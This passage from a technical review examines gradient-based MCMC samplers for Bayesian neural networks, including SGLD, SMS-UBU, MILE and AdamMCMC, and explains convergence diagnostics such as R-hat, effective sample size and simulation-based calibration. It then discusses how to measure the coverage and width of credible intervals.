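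For models with a nearly Gaussian posterior, the analyst can undo the inflation afterwards. *Scalable and Calibrated Sampling for Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Model* (2024) does this for regressions with group-specific effects. The method measures the covariance $\Sigma$ of the samples and the total noise $\Gamma$ of the sampler, then solves

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A = 2\Gamma$$

for $A$, the inverse of the posterior covariance, and rescales the samples to match. With 10,000 observations, the corrected variances were indistinguishable from those of an exact sampler, while plain SGLD gave variances that were too large. *Safe, Scalable, and Accurate Bayes Posterior Sampling* (2026) rescales samples in a similar way, and *Integrating Neural Encoders in Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Multimodal Data* (2026) applies the same equation to a model that includes neural encoders. For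 a network with 11 million weights, however, $A$ would have more than $10^{14}$ entries.

### Uneven noise

Real batch noise also differs from weight to weight, which makes it harder to control. Sommer, Diao and colleagues measured the effect on a 10-dimensional Gaussian whose variances range from 0.01 to 100 along its main axes. They added artificial noise to the gradient, first with the same variance in every coordinate and then with variances that differed by a factor of 10,000. For each method, they ran ten chains of a million samples from the centre of the distribution, using the step size that worked best for that method.

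The score was the squared error in the mean of $\theta^2$, divided by the variance of $\theta^2$. SGLD's score rose from 0.033 with even noise to 0.184 with uneven noise, while a full-batch baseline's was 0.0001. On a Gaussian, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 26%, 61% and 1.4% in the estimated variance.

If the errors were all overestimates, SGLD's intervals would be about 12% too wide with even noise and 27% too wide with uneven noise. But the squared score does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A step small enough for the noisiest coordinates may leave the widest directions unexplored, which would make intervals there too narrow. The test is also artificial, with ten dimensions and noise that Sommer and colleagues chose to be larger than the gradient.

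### Symmetric mini-batch splitting

One remedy is to order the batches so that their errors cancel. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, call their method SMS-UBU. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle the data and divide them into batches.
2. For each batch in turn, let the particle drift for half a step with friction and random noise (U), change its momentum using that batch's gradient (B), and let it drift for another half step (U).
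3. Go through the same batches again in reverse order, then reshuffle.

SMS-UBU goes through the batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels the leading error. Halving the step size cuts its bias to about a quarter, compared with half for ordinary random batches, and each step still uses only one batch. In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian, visiting shuffled batches without replacement did about as well as reversing the order.

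The proof requires a posterior with a single, well-behaved peak, and a neural network's posterior does not have one. Paulin and colleagues therefore sample a localized version of the posterior. They train a network and average its weights over the last epochs to get a centre $\theta^*$. They then subtract a penalty $|\theta-\theta^*|^2/(2\rho^2)$ from the log posterior, with $\rho \approx 0.14$ in their experiments.

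This penalty narrows the distribution considerably, reducing, for example, a weight's posterior standard deviation from 1 to 0.14. The credible intervals may shrink less, because some of these weights hardly affect the output, but each chain will still tend to understate the uncertainty. Running several chains, each around an independently trained network, restores part of the spread. Each chain takes 20 passes through the data to train the network and 40 to sample.

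### Microcanonical sampling from trained networks

In HMC, the puck speeds up as it slides downhill. Microcanonical Langevin sampling moves a particle at constant speed, and the gradient only turns it:

$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla\log\pi(\theta)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\right)$$

Here $u$ is the direction of motion, of length 1, $d$ is the number of weights, and $dW$ is random noise of strength $\eta$. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes any push along $u$. In the limit of small steps, the particle's positions follow the posterior for any value of $\eta$. The noise only steers the particle into unexplored regions. At each step, the sampler monitors the change in energy, which should be zero, and adjusts the step size to keep it small. This replaces an accept-or-reject step.

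Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles (MILE) apply this sampler to neural networks. MILE trains several networks from different random starts, typically 8 to 12, and begins one chain at each trained network. Trained networks are near peaks of the posterior rather than in its typical set, so each chain first takes 40,000 warm-up steps, then 10,000 to tune the sampler and 10,000 to collect samples. At two gradients per step, each chain computes 120,000 full-data gradients, about a ninth as many as NUTS used. Without the adjustments to step size and tuning, 78% to 86% of chains in one test ended in numerical failure.

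Initialization error is the main source of error in interval width here. If the warm-up is too short, each chain stays too close to its trained network, and its samples are so similar that the intervals come out too narrow. Pooling the chains can make the intervals too wide, because each chain counts equally even if its region holds little posterior probability. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues acknowledge that the trained starting points and the missing accept-or-reject step bias the samples. Their convergence diagnostic, which compares different stretches of the same chain, also stayed well above the usual cutoffs.

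MILE needs the full data set for every gradient. Its successor pSMILE uses batches and relies on the batch noise to change the particle's direction, instead of adding its own noise. This works only if the noise is equal across weights. In the 10-dimensional test, the plain batch version scored 0.003 with equal noise and 0.245 with unequal noise, which was worse than SGLD. pSMILE estimates the noise level of each weight's gradient and rescales the weights to make the noise roughly equal. The rescaling cut the score to 0.038, still much higher than the full-batch baseline's 0.0001.

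Larger networks also made the plain version unstable, so pSMILE rejects any step whose energy change exceeds the 98th percentile of its recent estimated distribution, and resets the momentum. This keeps more samples in regions of high posterior density, which Sommer, Diao and colleagues consider an advantage. It could also make intervals too narrow, because samples from the true posterior lie mostly away from the peak. The paper's tests on large networks measured prediction quality but not interval width.

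### Is the Metropolis correction worth its cost?

Most of these methods omit the accept-or-reject step, or Metropolis correction. Sommer and Rügamer defend this choice, arguing that in high dimensions the correction leads either to extremely low acceptance rates or to steps so small that the chain hardly moves, and that both make the Monte Carlo error large. With a reasonably small step, they expect discretization error to be the smallest source of error, so using a lot of computation to remove it makes the total error worse.

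Chok similarly considers an uncorrected sampler sensible for very large models when the computation needed for the correction outweighs the harm from the bias, provided the analyst compares results at several step sizes. *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) adds that one can run an uncorrected chain to reach the typical set and then switch to a corrected one.

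A corrected chain has the right stationary distribution at any step size, so the width of that distribution does not depend on tuning. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses MALA for this reason despite the extra computation. In *AdamMCMC*, Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023) try to make the correction practical for deep learning. Their algorithm takes an Adam step, adds random noise that is strongest along the direction of the step, and then accepts or rejects the move. Stretching the noise this way makes the reverse move more probable, which keeps the acceptance rate up. They prove that the chain leaves the target posterior unchanged. The *AdamMCMC* project page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reports about 15% extra training time on eight GPUs.

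The proof covers an accept-or-reject step that uses all the data. In their experiment on a particle-physics classifier with 366,160 weights, Bieringer and colleagues computed this step from batches of 512, which leaves some bias. The results suggest that the chain had not reached its target. The spread of the predictions grew steadily with the amount of noise in the proposal, which would not affect a converged, exact sampler. Changing the target's temperature by a factor of ten million should have changed the spread but made little difference. In this experiment, the user in effect set the interval width by choosing the noise level.

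In *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023), the same group shows that a chain whose accept-or-reject step uses batches converges to a different distribution, which is only as informative as a single batch. In the earlier example with 50,000 observations and batches of 500, this would make intervals roughly ten times too wide. They add a simple correction term to the loss and prove that the resulting distribution concentrates at the rate appropriate for the full data set. In a simulation with 10,401 weights, the correction term reduced the prediction error and the size of the credible regions.

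Some other exact samplers move in straight lines between random turns. In principle, they can use one observation at a time without bias, but this requires a bound on how strongly any single observation can affect the rate of turning. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) reports that no such bound is known for neural networks, and uses batches with some bias instead.

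Sommer and Rügamer's argument is convincing for full-batch samplers such as MILE, where a slightly smaller step makes the discretization error negligible. It is much weaker for samplers that use batches. In the Gaussian example, the finite step inflates the variance by about $h/4$, and batch noise inflates it by about $hv/4$, which is 100 times as much when $v = 100$. Batch noise can therefore dominate even when discretization error is tiny, and a Metropolis correction that uses batches does not remove it.

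### Which sampler to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the full data set fits in memory and how many gradients the analyst can afford.

| Network and data | Sampler | Computation per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand weights, full-data gradients cheap | NUTS | about 1 million full-data gradients |
| Up to about 100,000 weights, data fit in memory | MILE | 120,000 full-data gradients |
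| Hundreds of thousands of weights or more | SMS-UBU, pSMILE or cyclical SGLD | roughly 40 to 150 passes through the data, in batches |

Analysts have little reason to avoid NUTS on the smallest problems. On four data sets with up to about 1,500 rows, it needed less than 2.5 minutes of sampling for a network with two layers of 16 units. On a data set with 45,730 rows, NUTS took 153 minutes and MILE took 20. For a network with 5,426 weights, NUTS took several hours and MILE took less than half an hour. An analyst who needs MILE for the full problem can still run NUTS on a smaller network or a subset of the data and compare the interval widths.

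With millions of weights, only samplers that use mini-batches are practical. Sommer and Rügamer list applications of SMS-UBU to an image classifier with 73 million weights and of SGHMC to 218 million weights of a language model. They also estimate that sampling now takes about as long as training. If there is only enough compute for a few chains, it is better to start them from separately trained networks than to run one long chain, which will probably stay in one region of the posterior.

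For any sampler without an exact correction, the analyst should repeat part of the run with half the step size, and for batch-based samplers also with a larger batch. The new chains need enough steps to travel as far as the original ones, because covering less distance can make the intervals narrower. If the intervals shrink, the original ones were probably too wide because of discretization or batch noise. If they stay the same, those errors are probably small, but the chains may still be too close to where they started.

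## Checking that the samples represent the posterior

Six further checks test whether the chains have left their starting points and whether they have missed part of the posterior, which halving the step size does not show. An analyst should run them before looking at any interval, because several kinds of sampling failure produce narrow intervals, which are tempting to accept.

### Burn-in and trend plots

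A chain takes time to move from its starting point to the region that holds most of the posterior probability. Analysts discard the samples from this period, called the burn-in. To decide how many to discard, they plot several quantities against the iteration number and look for where the trends end. Useful quantities are the log posterior density, the estimated noise standard deviation and the network's output at a few inputs, including some far from the training data.

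If the chain starts from random weights, the log posterior density rises as the fit improves. If it starts from a trained network, the density should fall, because training ends near a peak and typical samples lie well below it. For a Gaussian posterior, the drop averages half the number of weights, or about 15 for the 31-weight network. Someone used to training curves may mistake this drop for a fault, but it is worse if the density stays at the trained network's level, because the chain has then not reached the typical set and its intervals will be too narrow.

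A flat plot of the posterior density is necessary but not sufficient to show that the samples represent the posterior. *The Traceplot Thickens* (2024) points out that these plots mislead when several modes (separate peaks) have similar likelihood. Chains can then show the same flat line while sampling different modes.

To check a claim about interval width, it helps to plot the width against the number of samples. The analyst computes the 90% interval at a few inputs from the first 100 samples after burn-in, then from the first 200, 400 and so on. If the width keeps growing, the chain is still exploring the posterior.

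Izmailov and colleagues chose their burn-in by discarding different numbers of initial samples, averaging the next 100 from each of three HMC chains, and comparing the quality of the predictions. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, quality showed no trend, so ten iterations would have been enough. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 iterations. They discarded 50 on both datasets. A CIFAR-10 iteration took about an hour on 512 specialized chips, so burn-in took about two days. Prediction quality can level off before the spread of the outputs does, so this check supports their predictions better than it would support an interval width.

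### R-hat

The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It applies to one quantity $\psi$ at a time, such as a weight or the output at one input. Suppose $M$ chains have $N$ draws each, and chain $m$ has mean $\bar\psi_m$ and variance $s_m^2$. With $\bar\psi$ as the overall mean,

$$W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m^2, \qquad \frac{B}{N} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\bar\psi_m - \bar\psi\big)^2, \qquad \hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W + \frac{B}{N}}{W}}$$

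$W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B/N$ is the variance of the chain means. If all chains sample the same distribution for long enough, their means nearly agree and R-hat is close to 1. Roughly, R-hat is the standard deviation of the pooled chains divided by that of a typical chain. If R-hat is 1.25, intervals from a single chain are probably about a fifth too narrow.

Papamarkou and colleagues report that the recommended R-hat cutoff has tightened from 1.1 in 2004 to 1.01 now, with at least four chains. The newer cutoff comes from Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, who found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before convergence, because the chains may first gather in the centre of the distribution and only later spread out. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which exposes a chain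 that is still drifting.

Even so, the R-hat formula compares only the means of the chains, which is a serious weakness when interval width matters. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one of which had a third of the variance of the others. That chain's intervals would be 42% too narrow, yet R-hat stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. They propose replacing each draw by its distance from the pooled median, computing R-hat again and reporting the larger of the two values. They also replace the draws by their ranks, rescaled to look Gaussian, so that a few extreme values cannot hide a difference between chains.

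R-hat also cannot detect an error that all chains share. In the earlier SGLD example, batch noise made the intervals almost four times too wide. Several such chains would agree, so R-hat would be close to 1.

### Effective sample size

Successive draws from a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 draws may contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart, the effective sample size (ESS) of a chain of length $N$ is

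$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t}$$

Low ESS does more than make the width unstable from run to run. It also makes a single chain's interval too narrow on average, even if the chain starts at a typical point of the posterior and needs no burn-in. Take 200 draws in which neighbours have correlation 0.98 and the correlation falls off as $\rho_t = 0.98^t$. The sum gives an ESS of 200/99, or about two independent draws. The variance of the draws around their own mean falls short of the true variance $\sigma^2$ by the variance of that mean:

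$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2 - \operatorname{Var}(\bar\psi) = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{199}\Big(1-\frac{t}{200}\Big)0.98^t\Big]\right) \approx \sigma^2(1 - 0.375)$$

On average, the sample variance is about 62% of the true variance, so the intervals are about a fifth too narrow. Keeping only every tenth draw makes the draws less correlated but doesn't widen the intervals, because the chain has still covered the same small part of the posterior. Pooling four such chains, started from separate typical points, reduces the shortfall in width to about 5%, and running one chain for 10,000 draws reduces it to under 1%.

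Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total ESS of at least 400. At an ESS of 400, the width of a 90% interval has a standard error of about 4% if the outputs are roughly Gaussian. The bulk ESS describes the centre of the distribution, while the tail ESS is the smaller of the ESS values for the 5th and 95th percentiles. The tail ESS matters here because those percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval, and it is often lower than the bulk ESS.

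Samples from neural network posteriors often have an effective sample size (ESS) below 400. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* tested samplers that change direction at random times, with 10 million gradient evaluations per chain. It reports bulk ESS values of only 70 to 170 and does not claim full convergence. With an ESS that low, the width of a 90% interval has a standard error of at least 7% to 11%, so a 5% difference in width between two methods could be sampling error.

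### Why weights and outputs disagree

An analyst can compute R-hat for each weight or for the network's outputs, and the two often lead to opposite conclusions. Izmailov and colleagues computed both for their HMC chains. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and about 98% on IMDB. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

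Much of this disagreement comes from symmetry. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of $a_j$, $u_j$ and $w_j$ for one unit, because tanh is odd. With ten hidden units, this gives $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, weight settings for the same function. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, they all have the same posterior density. An exact sampler would visit all of them, so the average of every $w_j$ would be zero.

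No practical chain visits every symmetric copy of the posterior. One chain may settle where $w_1$ is near 2 and another where it is near −2, with identical outputs. R-hat is then very large for $w_1$ but close to 1 for the output. Missing some copies does not affect the credible interval for the output, because they would contribute the same outputs.

Other work shows the same pattern. The tutorial *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023) ran five chains on each of four data sets and found much larger R-hat values for the weights of a neural network than for the weights of a linear regression. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports reasonably good diagnostics for the outputs and weaker ones for the weights. Adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics did not appreciably change the posterior summaries of the outputs.

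Averaging R-hat over all weights is misleading too. *Connecting the Dots* found that, in a seven-layer network, chains stayed in separate modes in the first layer but moved widely in the deeper ones. The large within-chain variance in the deeper layers lowers their R-hat, so the average can suggest convergence when the first layer has not converged.

Checking the outputs is right for credible intervals, but the HMC evidence has two limits. Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat without the usual square root, so with three chains their 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 on the usual scale, which is stricter than the old cutoff but looser than 1.01. Their formula also compares only the chain means, so it does not test whether the chains agree about the spread, which determines the width of an interval. The result is good evidence that the three chains largely agreed on average predictions, but weaker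 evidence that they agreed on intervals.

*Connecting the Dots* argues against applying R-hat to outputs at all, because in its experiments chains gave substantially different outputs even when the pooled predictions were well calibrated. Pooling is useful because chains visit different modes, so the paper proposes checking each chain separately, which does not penalize differences between chains. For the outputs, it tracks the log of the average probability that a chain's samples so far give to held-out labels. For the weights, it cuts each chain into four pieces and computes R-hat among them. Well-performing, calibrated models had R-hat values near or below 1.1.

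Checking chains separately is reasonable if the goal is good predictions, but it is a poor test of interval width. Chains that disagree about an output have each sampled only part of the posterior, so the width of the pooled interval depends on which parts they happened to reach.

### Several chains from separate starts

Suppose the posterior for the output at some input has two equally probable modes, at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 5th and 95th percentiles are −1.26 and 1.26, so the true 90% interval is about 2.5 wide. Samples from a chain stuck in one mode give an interval only 0.66 wide, which contains about 45% of the posterior probability.

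That chain looks converged when examined alone. Its trend plots are flat, its ESS can be in the thousands, and R-hat among pieces of the chain is 1. Adding a second chain in the other mode reveals the problem. The variance within each chain is 0.04 and the variance of the two means is 2, so R-hat is $\sqrt{2.04/0.04}$, or about 7. Splitting the chains and using ranks lowers R-hat to about 1.8, still far above any commonly used cutoff. The combined ESS falls from thousands to about the number of modes, as Vehtari and colleagues point out.

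This works only if the chains land in different modes. If each chain is equally likely to end up in either of two modes, all the chains land in the same mode half the time with two chains, one time in eight with four, and about once in 500 with ten. When four chains split three to one, pooling them gives the modes the wrong weights, but the 90% interval is still 2.47 wide. An uneven split has little effect on the width here, whereas missing a mode cuts it by about three quarters.

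The chains' starting points should be more spread out than the posterior, or the chains can agree simply because they began close together. Izmailov and colleagues ran two HMC chains on a synthetic regression with 120 data points and obtained almost identical predictive bands. But they drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the prior. Both chains began close to zero, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from scattered starts.

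A common alternative is to start chains from separately trained networks. These fit the data and usually lie in different modes, but they cover only the modes that training tends to find. Random starts avoid that bias but can leave chains stuck where the posterior density is practically zero. To screen out such chains, *Connecting the Dots* kept only those that predicted better than a linear regression. Analysts who do the same should set the rule in advance, because dropping chains after seeing their intervals can produce almost any width.

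### Simulation-based calibration

The checks so far compare samples with other samples. Simulation-based calibration compares them with a known truth, on data that the analyst generates from the model. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, developed the current form of the method. For a neural network it goes as follows:

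1. Draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and choose an input $x_*$.
2. Simulate a data set from the network with those weights, including the label noise.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data and keep $L$ nearly independent draws.
4. Count how many of the $L$ sampled outputs at $x_*$ lie below the true output $f(x_*,\tilde\theta)$. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to $L$.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

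If the sampler is exact, the true output is one more draw from the same posterior as the $L$ samples, so every rank is equally likely. The histogram of ranks should then be flat apart from random variation.

The shape of an uneven histogram indicates the type of error. If intervals are too narrow, the true output falls outside the samples too often, and ranks pile up at both ends. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and outputs that are too high or too low on average produce a slope. Correlated draws also pile up ranks at the ends, so Talts and colleagues thin each chain to approximately independent draws before computing ranks.

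More simulations let the method detect smaller errors. If the intervals are half as wide as they should be, about 52% of the ranks fall in the lowest or highest tenth instead of 20%, which is easy to detect with 200 simulations. If the intervals are 10% too narrow, the share is 25%, and it takes about 600 simulations to put that three standard errors above 20%. For NUTS on small regression problems, 2.5 minutes per run was enough. At that rate, 600 runs take 25 hours on one machine, and they can run in parallel. The method takes too much computation for networks the size of the CIFAR-10 classifier, so the analyst has to test the sampler on a smaller network.

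Ranking outputs alone can miss a sampler that ignores the data. If a faulty sampler returns draws from the prior, the true output is also a draw from the prior, so the ranks are uniform and the sampler passes, although its intervals may be far too wide. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, detect such samplers by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, above all the likelihood of the whole data set. They tested this on a model whose posterior has an exact formula. With three observations, ranking the likelihood took only a handful of simulations to expose a sampler that ignored all the data, and about 20 to expose one that ignored a single observation. With 20 observations, ignoring one barely showed even after 1,000 simulations.

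Ranking the likelihood also detected a sampler that got each parameter's distribution right but left out the correlations between parameters. Mean-field variational inference makes this kind of error by design. Ranking network outputs can also help detect it, because each output depends on many weights.

Simulation-based calibration tests the computation, including the code. When Talts and colleagues simulated data with a prior standard deviation of 10 and fitted a model with a standard deviation of 1, the ranks piled up at both ends, revealing the mismatch. The method cannot test whether the model suits the real data, because the simulated data come from the model itself. An analyst who fixes the noise at 0.25 when it is really 0.5 will see a flat rank histogram and still get intervals that are too narrow on real data.

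Good results are also averages over data sets simulated from the prior, and the posterior may be harder to sample from for the real data than for most simulated data sets. Modrák and colleagues suggest keeping only simulated data sets that resemble the real one, if the analyst can state a simple criterion for plausible data.

### Models with exact answers

Some models have a posterior with a known formula, so the analyst can compare the sampler's interval directly with the right one. Freezing the hidden layer turns the small network into such a model. With $a_j$, $u_j$ and the noise $\sigma$ fixed, the output is a linear function of $c$ and the ten $w_j$, which makes this a Bayesian linear regression with 11 unknowns. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector containing 1 and the ten tanh values, and let $\Phi$ have one row $\phi(x_i)^\top$ per data point. The posterior is Gaussian with covariance and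 mean

$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma\,\Phi^\top y$$

and the exact 90% credible interval for the output at $x_*$ is

$$\phi(x_*)^\top m \;\pm\; 1.645\sqrt{\phi(x_*)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x_*)}$$

The analyst runs the same sampler code on this model and compares the widths at several inputs. With an ESS of 10,000, the estimated width is accurate to about 1%, so the 7% excess of an uncorrected Langevin sampler with a large step is easy to see. This test can therefore reveal errors that all chains share, which R-hat cannot detect.

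The main limitation, as Talts and colleagues note, is that models with known answers usually have a different structure from the models people want to use. A linear regression posterior has a single mode, for example, and the tutorial's R-hat results show that a procedure can converge well on a linear model and poorly on a neural network. Passing the check on a linear regression therefore rules out coding errors and badly chosen step sizes for that model, but gives little evidence that the sampler can cover several modes. The two-mode distribution above is a useful extra test, because its 90% interval is also known exactly and a sampler has to cross between the modes to reproduce it.

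### What no diagnostic can rule out

None of these checks can rule out that every chain missed some region of the posterior. Newer diagnostics have the same limitation. *NFDiag* (2026) fits a normalizing flow, a flexible density model, to samples from a high-dimensional chain and compares its loss on training and validation samples. Both sets come from the sampler, so the comparison can't detect a region that the sampler missed.

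Missing even a small mode can make the interval much too narrow. Suppose the mode at +1 holds only 10% of the probability and the mode at −1 holds the rest. The true 90% interval is then about 2.3 wide, but chains that all stay at −1 give a width of 0.66. If each chain has a 10% chance of starting in the smaller mode, four chains all miss it 66% of the time, and it takes 29 chains to bring that below 5%. In a real network, nobody knows how many such modes exist or how likely a chain is to find them. *Connecting the Dots* cites an estimate of more than $10^{200}$ symmetric modes even in small networks. These are copies that give the same outputs, but there are so many that no analyst can search the weight space exhaustively for modes that do change the outputs.

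Sommer and Rügamer concede that no one can guarantee convergence for a high-dimensional network on a realistic budget, and they describe better convergence diagnostics for these models as an open problem. They argue that sampling is still worthwhile because it often gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates than the alternatives. This supports using the samples but does not show that an interval is as wide as the exact posterior's. The remaining error also tends to make intervals too narrow, because missing a mode usually narrows them. An undetected failure can therefore produce the same narrow intervals that advocates of gradient-based sampling predict.

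## Measuring interval width and coverage

A credible interval can be narrow because the data are informative or because the sampler failed. Its width therefore means little until the analyst knows how often such intervals contain the truth.

### Estimating coverage and width

In a simulation the analyst chooses the true function $f_0$, so coverage is easy to count. Suppose the analyst simulates $R$ data sets and fits the network to each. For data set $r$, the interval at test input $x_m$ runs from $L_r(x_m)$ to $U_r(x_m)$. With $M$ test inputs, the estimated coverage and mean width are

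$$\hat C = \frac{1}{RM}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big\{L_r(x_m)\le f_0(x_m)\le U_r(x_m)\big\}, \qquad \hat W = \frac{1}{RM}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(U_r(x_m)-L_r(x_m)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. Ries and colleagues used the same formulas for their classifiers, with the true class probability in place of $f_0$.

Intervals from one data set tend to miss together because they come from the same sampled networks. If noise in the data pushes the fitted curve too high in some region, every interval there may miss. A thousand test inputs on one data set therefore give much less information about coverage than a thousand data sets. To get a sound standard error from $R$ data sets, the analyst computes the coverage on each one and divides the standard deviation of the $R$ coverages by $\sqrt{R}$.

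Credible intervals usually widen away from the training data, so a few distant test inputs can dominate their mean width. It is safer to report the width separately for inputs inside and outside the range of the training data.

### Three meanings of coverage

An interval that contains the truth "90% of the time" could do so over three different kinds of repetition, and each requires different data.

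| Coverage over | What changes each time | Data needed | Interval tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the prior | The true weights and the data set | Simulated from the model itself | Credible or prediction |
| Repeated data sets with a fixed truth | The data set | Simulated from a function the analyst chooses | Credible or prediction |
| Held-out labels | The test input and its label | Real data are enough | Prediction only |

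Credible intervals from an exact posterior always have the stated coverage when averaged over true values drawn from the prior, and simulation-based calibration tests whether a sampler achieves this. But coverage can vary widely between true values. Suppose an unknown quantity has a standard Gaussian prior, and the analyst observes it once with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The posterior centres on half the observed value, and the 90% credible interval extends 1.16 to either side. If the true value is 0, the interval contains it in 98% of repeated observations. The coverage is 91% for a true value of 1, 63% for 2 and 25% for 3. The average over the prior is still exactly 90%, because the prior rarely produces values as extreme as 3.

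Frequentist coverage is a stricter standard. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) defines a confidence region as one that contains the true parameter with at least the stated probability, whatever the parameter's value. The interval in the example fails this test at 2 and 3, although it is the exact Bayesian answer. A network's credible intervals can fail in the same way when the true function is unusual under the prior. A simulation should therefore include several true functions, some of them wigglier or steeper than the prior favours.

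With real data, nobody knows the true function, so coverage has to be measured on held-out labels. These labels contain noise, so they can test only the prediction interval, and errors in the credible interval barely change its coverage when noise makes up most of the width. In the earlier invented example, the standard deviation was 0.24 for the sampled outputs and 0.5 for the noise. If a faulty method halved the spread of the outputs, its 90% credible intervals would contain the true function only 59% of the time, but its 90% prediction intervals would still contain 87% of new labels.

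Coverage of held-out labels also depends on the particular training set. In *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, Staber and Da Veiga (2022) drew 500 independent training sets for each of several artificial regression problems. With SGLD, coverage (the share of held-out labels inside the 95% intervals) varied widely between training sets. It had a good chance of being near 95% for a single training set, even though the average over all of them was far lower, so an analyst with only one data set could easily have concluded that the intervals were sound. For real problems, where only one training set is available, Staber and Da Veiga suggest imitating new ones by resampling, for example with the bootstrap.

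### Coverage at a given input

Marginal coverage averages over test inputs as well as training sets, while conditional coverage holds the input fixed. For a prediction interval $\hat C(x)$ with a target of 90%, the two requirements are

$$\text{marginal: } P\big(y_*\in \hat C(x_*)\big)\ge 0.9, \qquad \text{conditional: } P\big(y_*\in \hat C(x_*)\mid x_*=x\big)\ge 0.9 \ \text{ for almost every } x$$

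A method can have the right marginal coverage, which is averaged over all inputs, without having the right conditional coverage, which is measured at each input. For example, if its 90% intervals cover the true value 95% of the time at four fifths of the inputs and 70% of the time at the rest, the marginal coverage is exactly 90%. The inputs with 70% coverage may well be the ones that matter most, such as unusual cases far from the training data.

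Staber and Da Veiga could measure conditional coverage because they had 500 training sets for every test input. In one of their problems, some test inputs lay outside the range of the training data. SGLD, its momentum variants, and deep ensembles all predicted accurately there but had trouble reaching the target coverage. Tests on inputs that resemble the training data would not reveal this shortfall.

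Real data usually contain only one label per input, which is too few to estimate coverage at that input. Evaluators can instead group held-out examples, for instance by distance from the training data or by interval width, and compute coverage in each group.

### Why expected calibration error misses the interval

For classifiers, many papers report the expected calibration error (ECE) as evidence of good uncertainty estimates. With $n$ predictions sorted into $B$ bins, its formula is

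$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The formula does not use the endpoints of the credible interval, because the confidence is already an average over the sampled networks.

Suppose 1,000 inputs all have a true class probability of 0.7. One method's networks give probabilities between 0.69 and 0.71, another's between 0.5 and 0.9, and both average 0.7. The two methods have the same ECE, although the second method's intervals are 20 times as wide. If all the networks of a third method gave 0.65, its ECE would be only about 0.05, but none of its intervals would contain the true probability.

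In the simulation by Ries and colleagues, the bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout had the same ECE as MCMC and the deep ensemble, but the 90% intervals covered the true probability 84% of the time for the bootstrap and 67% for Monte Carlo dropout. Ries and colleagues conclude that ECE is a check on aleatoric uncertainty, and that checking epistemic uncertainty requires measuring interval coverage and width.

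### What theory says about coverage in neural networks

The classical argument for trusting credible intervals is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As Haußmann and colleagues state it, with $N$ observations, an estimate $\hat\theta$, a true parameter $\theta_0$ and Fisher information $I(\theta_0)$, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\ \to\ \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ I(\theta_0)^{-1}\big)$$

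For a single parameter, the 90% credible interval then approaches $\hat\theta \pm 1.645/\sqrt{N\,I(\theta_0)}$. This is also the usual 90% confidence interval, so the prior no longer matters. With finite data the two intervals can still differ, especially if the prior is informative or the model is wrong.

Because the theorem fails for a network's individual weights, theorists have proved versions of it for summaries of the function. Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, do so for deep networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Their main conditions are these:

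- The labels have Gaussian noise of known variance.
- The true function is smooth. Its smoothness $\alpha$, roughly the number of derivatives it has, must be smaller than the number of inputs $p$.
- The prior sets many of the weights below the top layer to exactly zero.
- The depth of the network grows with the number of observations $n$ like $\log n$, and the number of nonzero weights grows at most like $n^{p/(2\alpha+p)}$.

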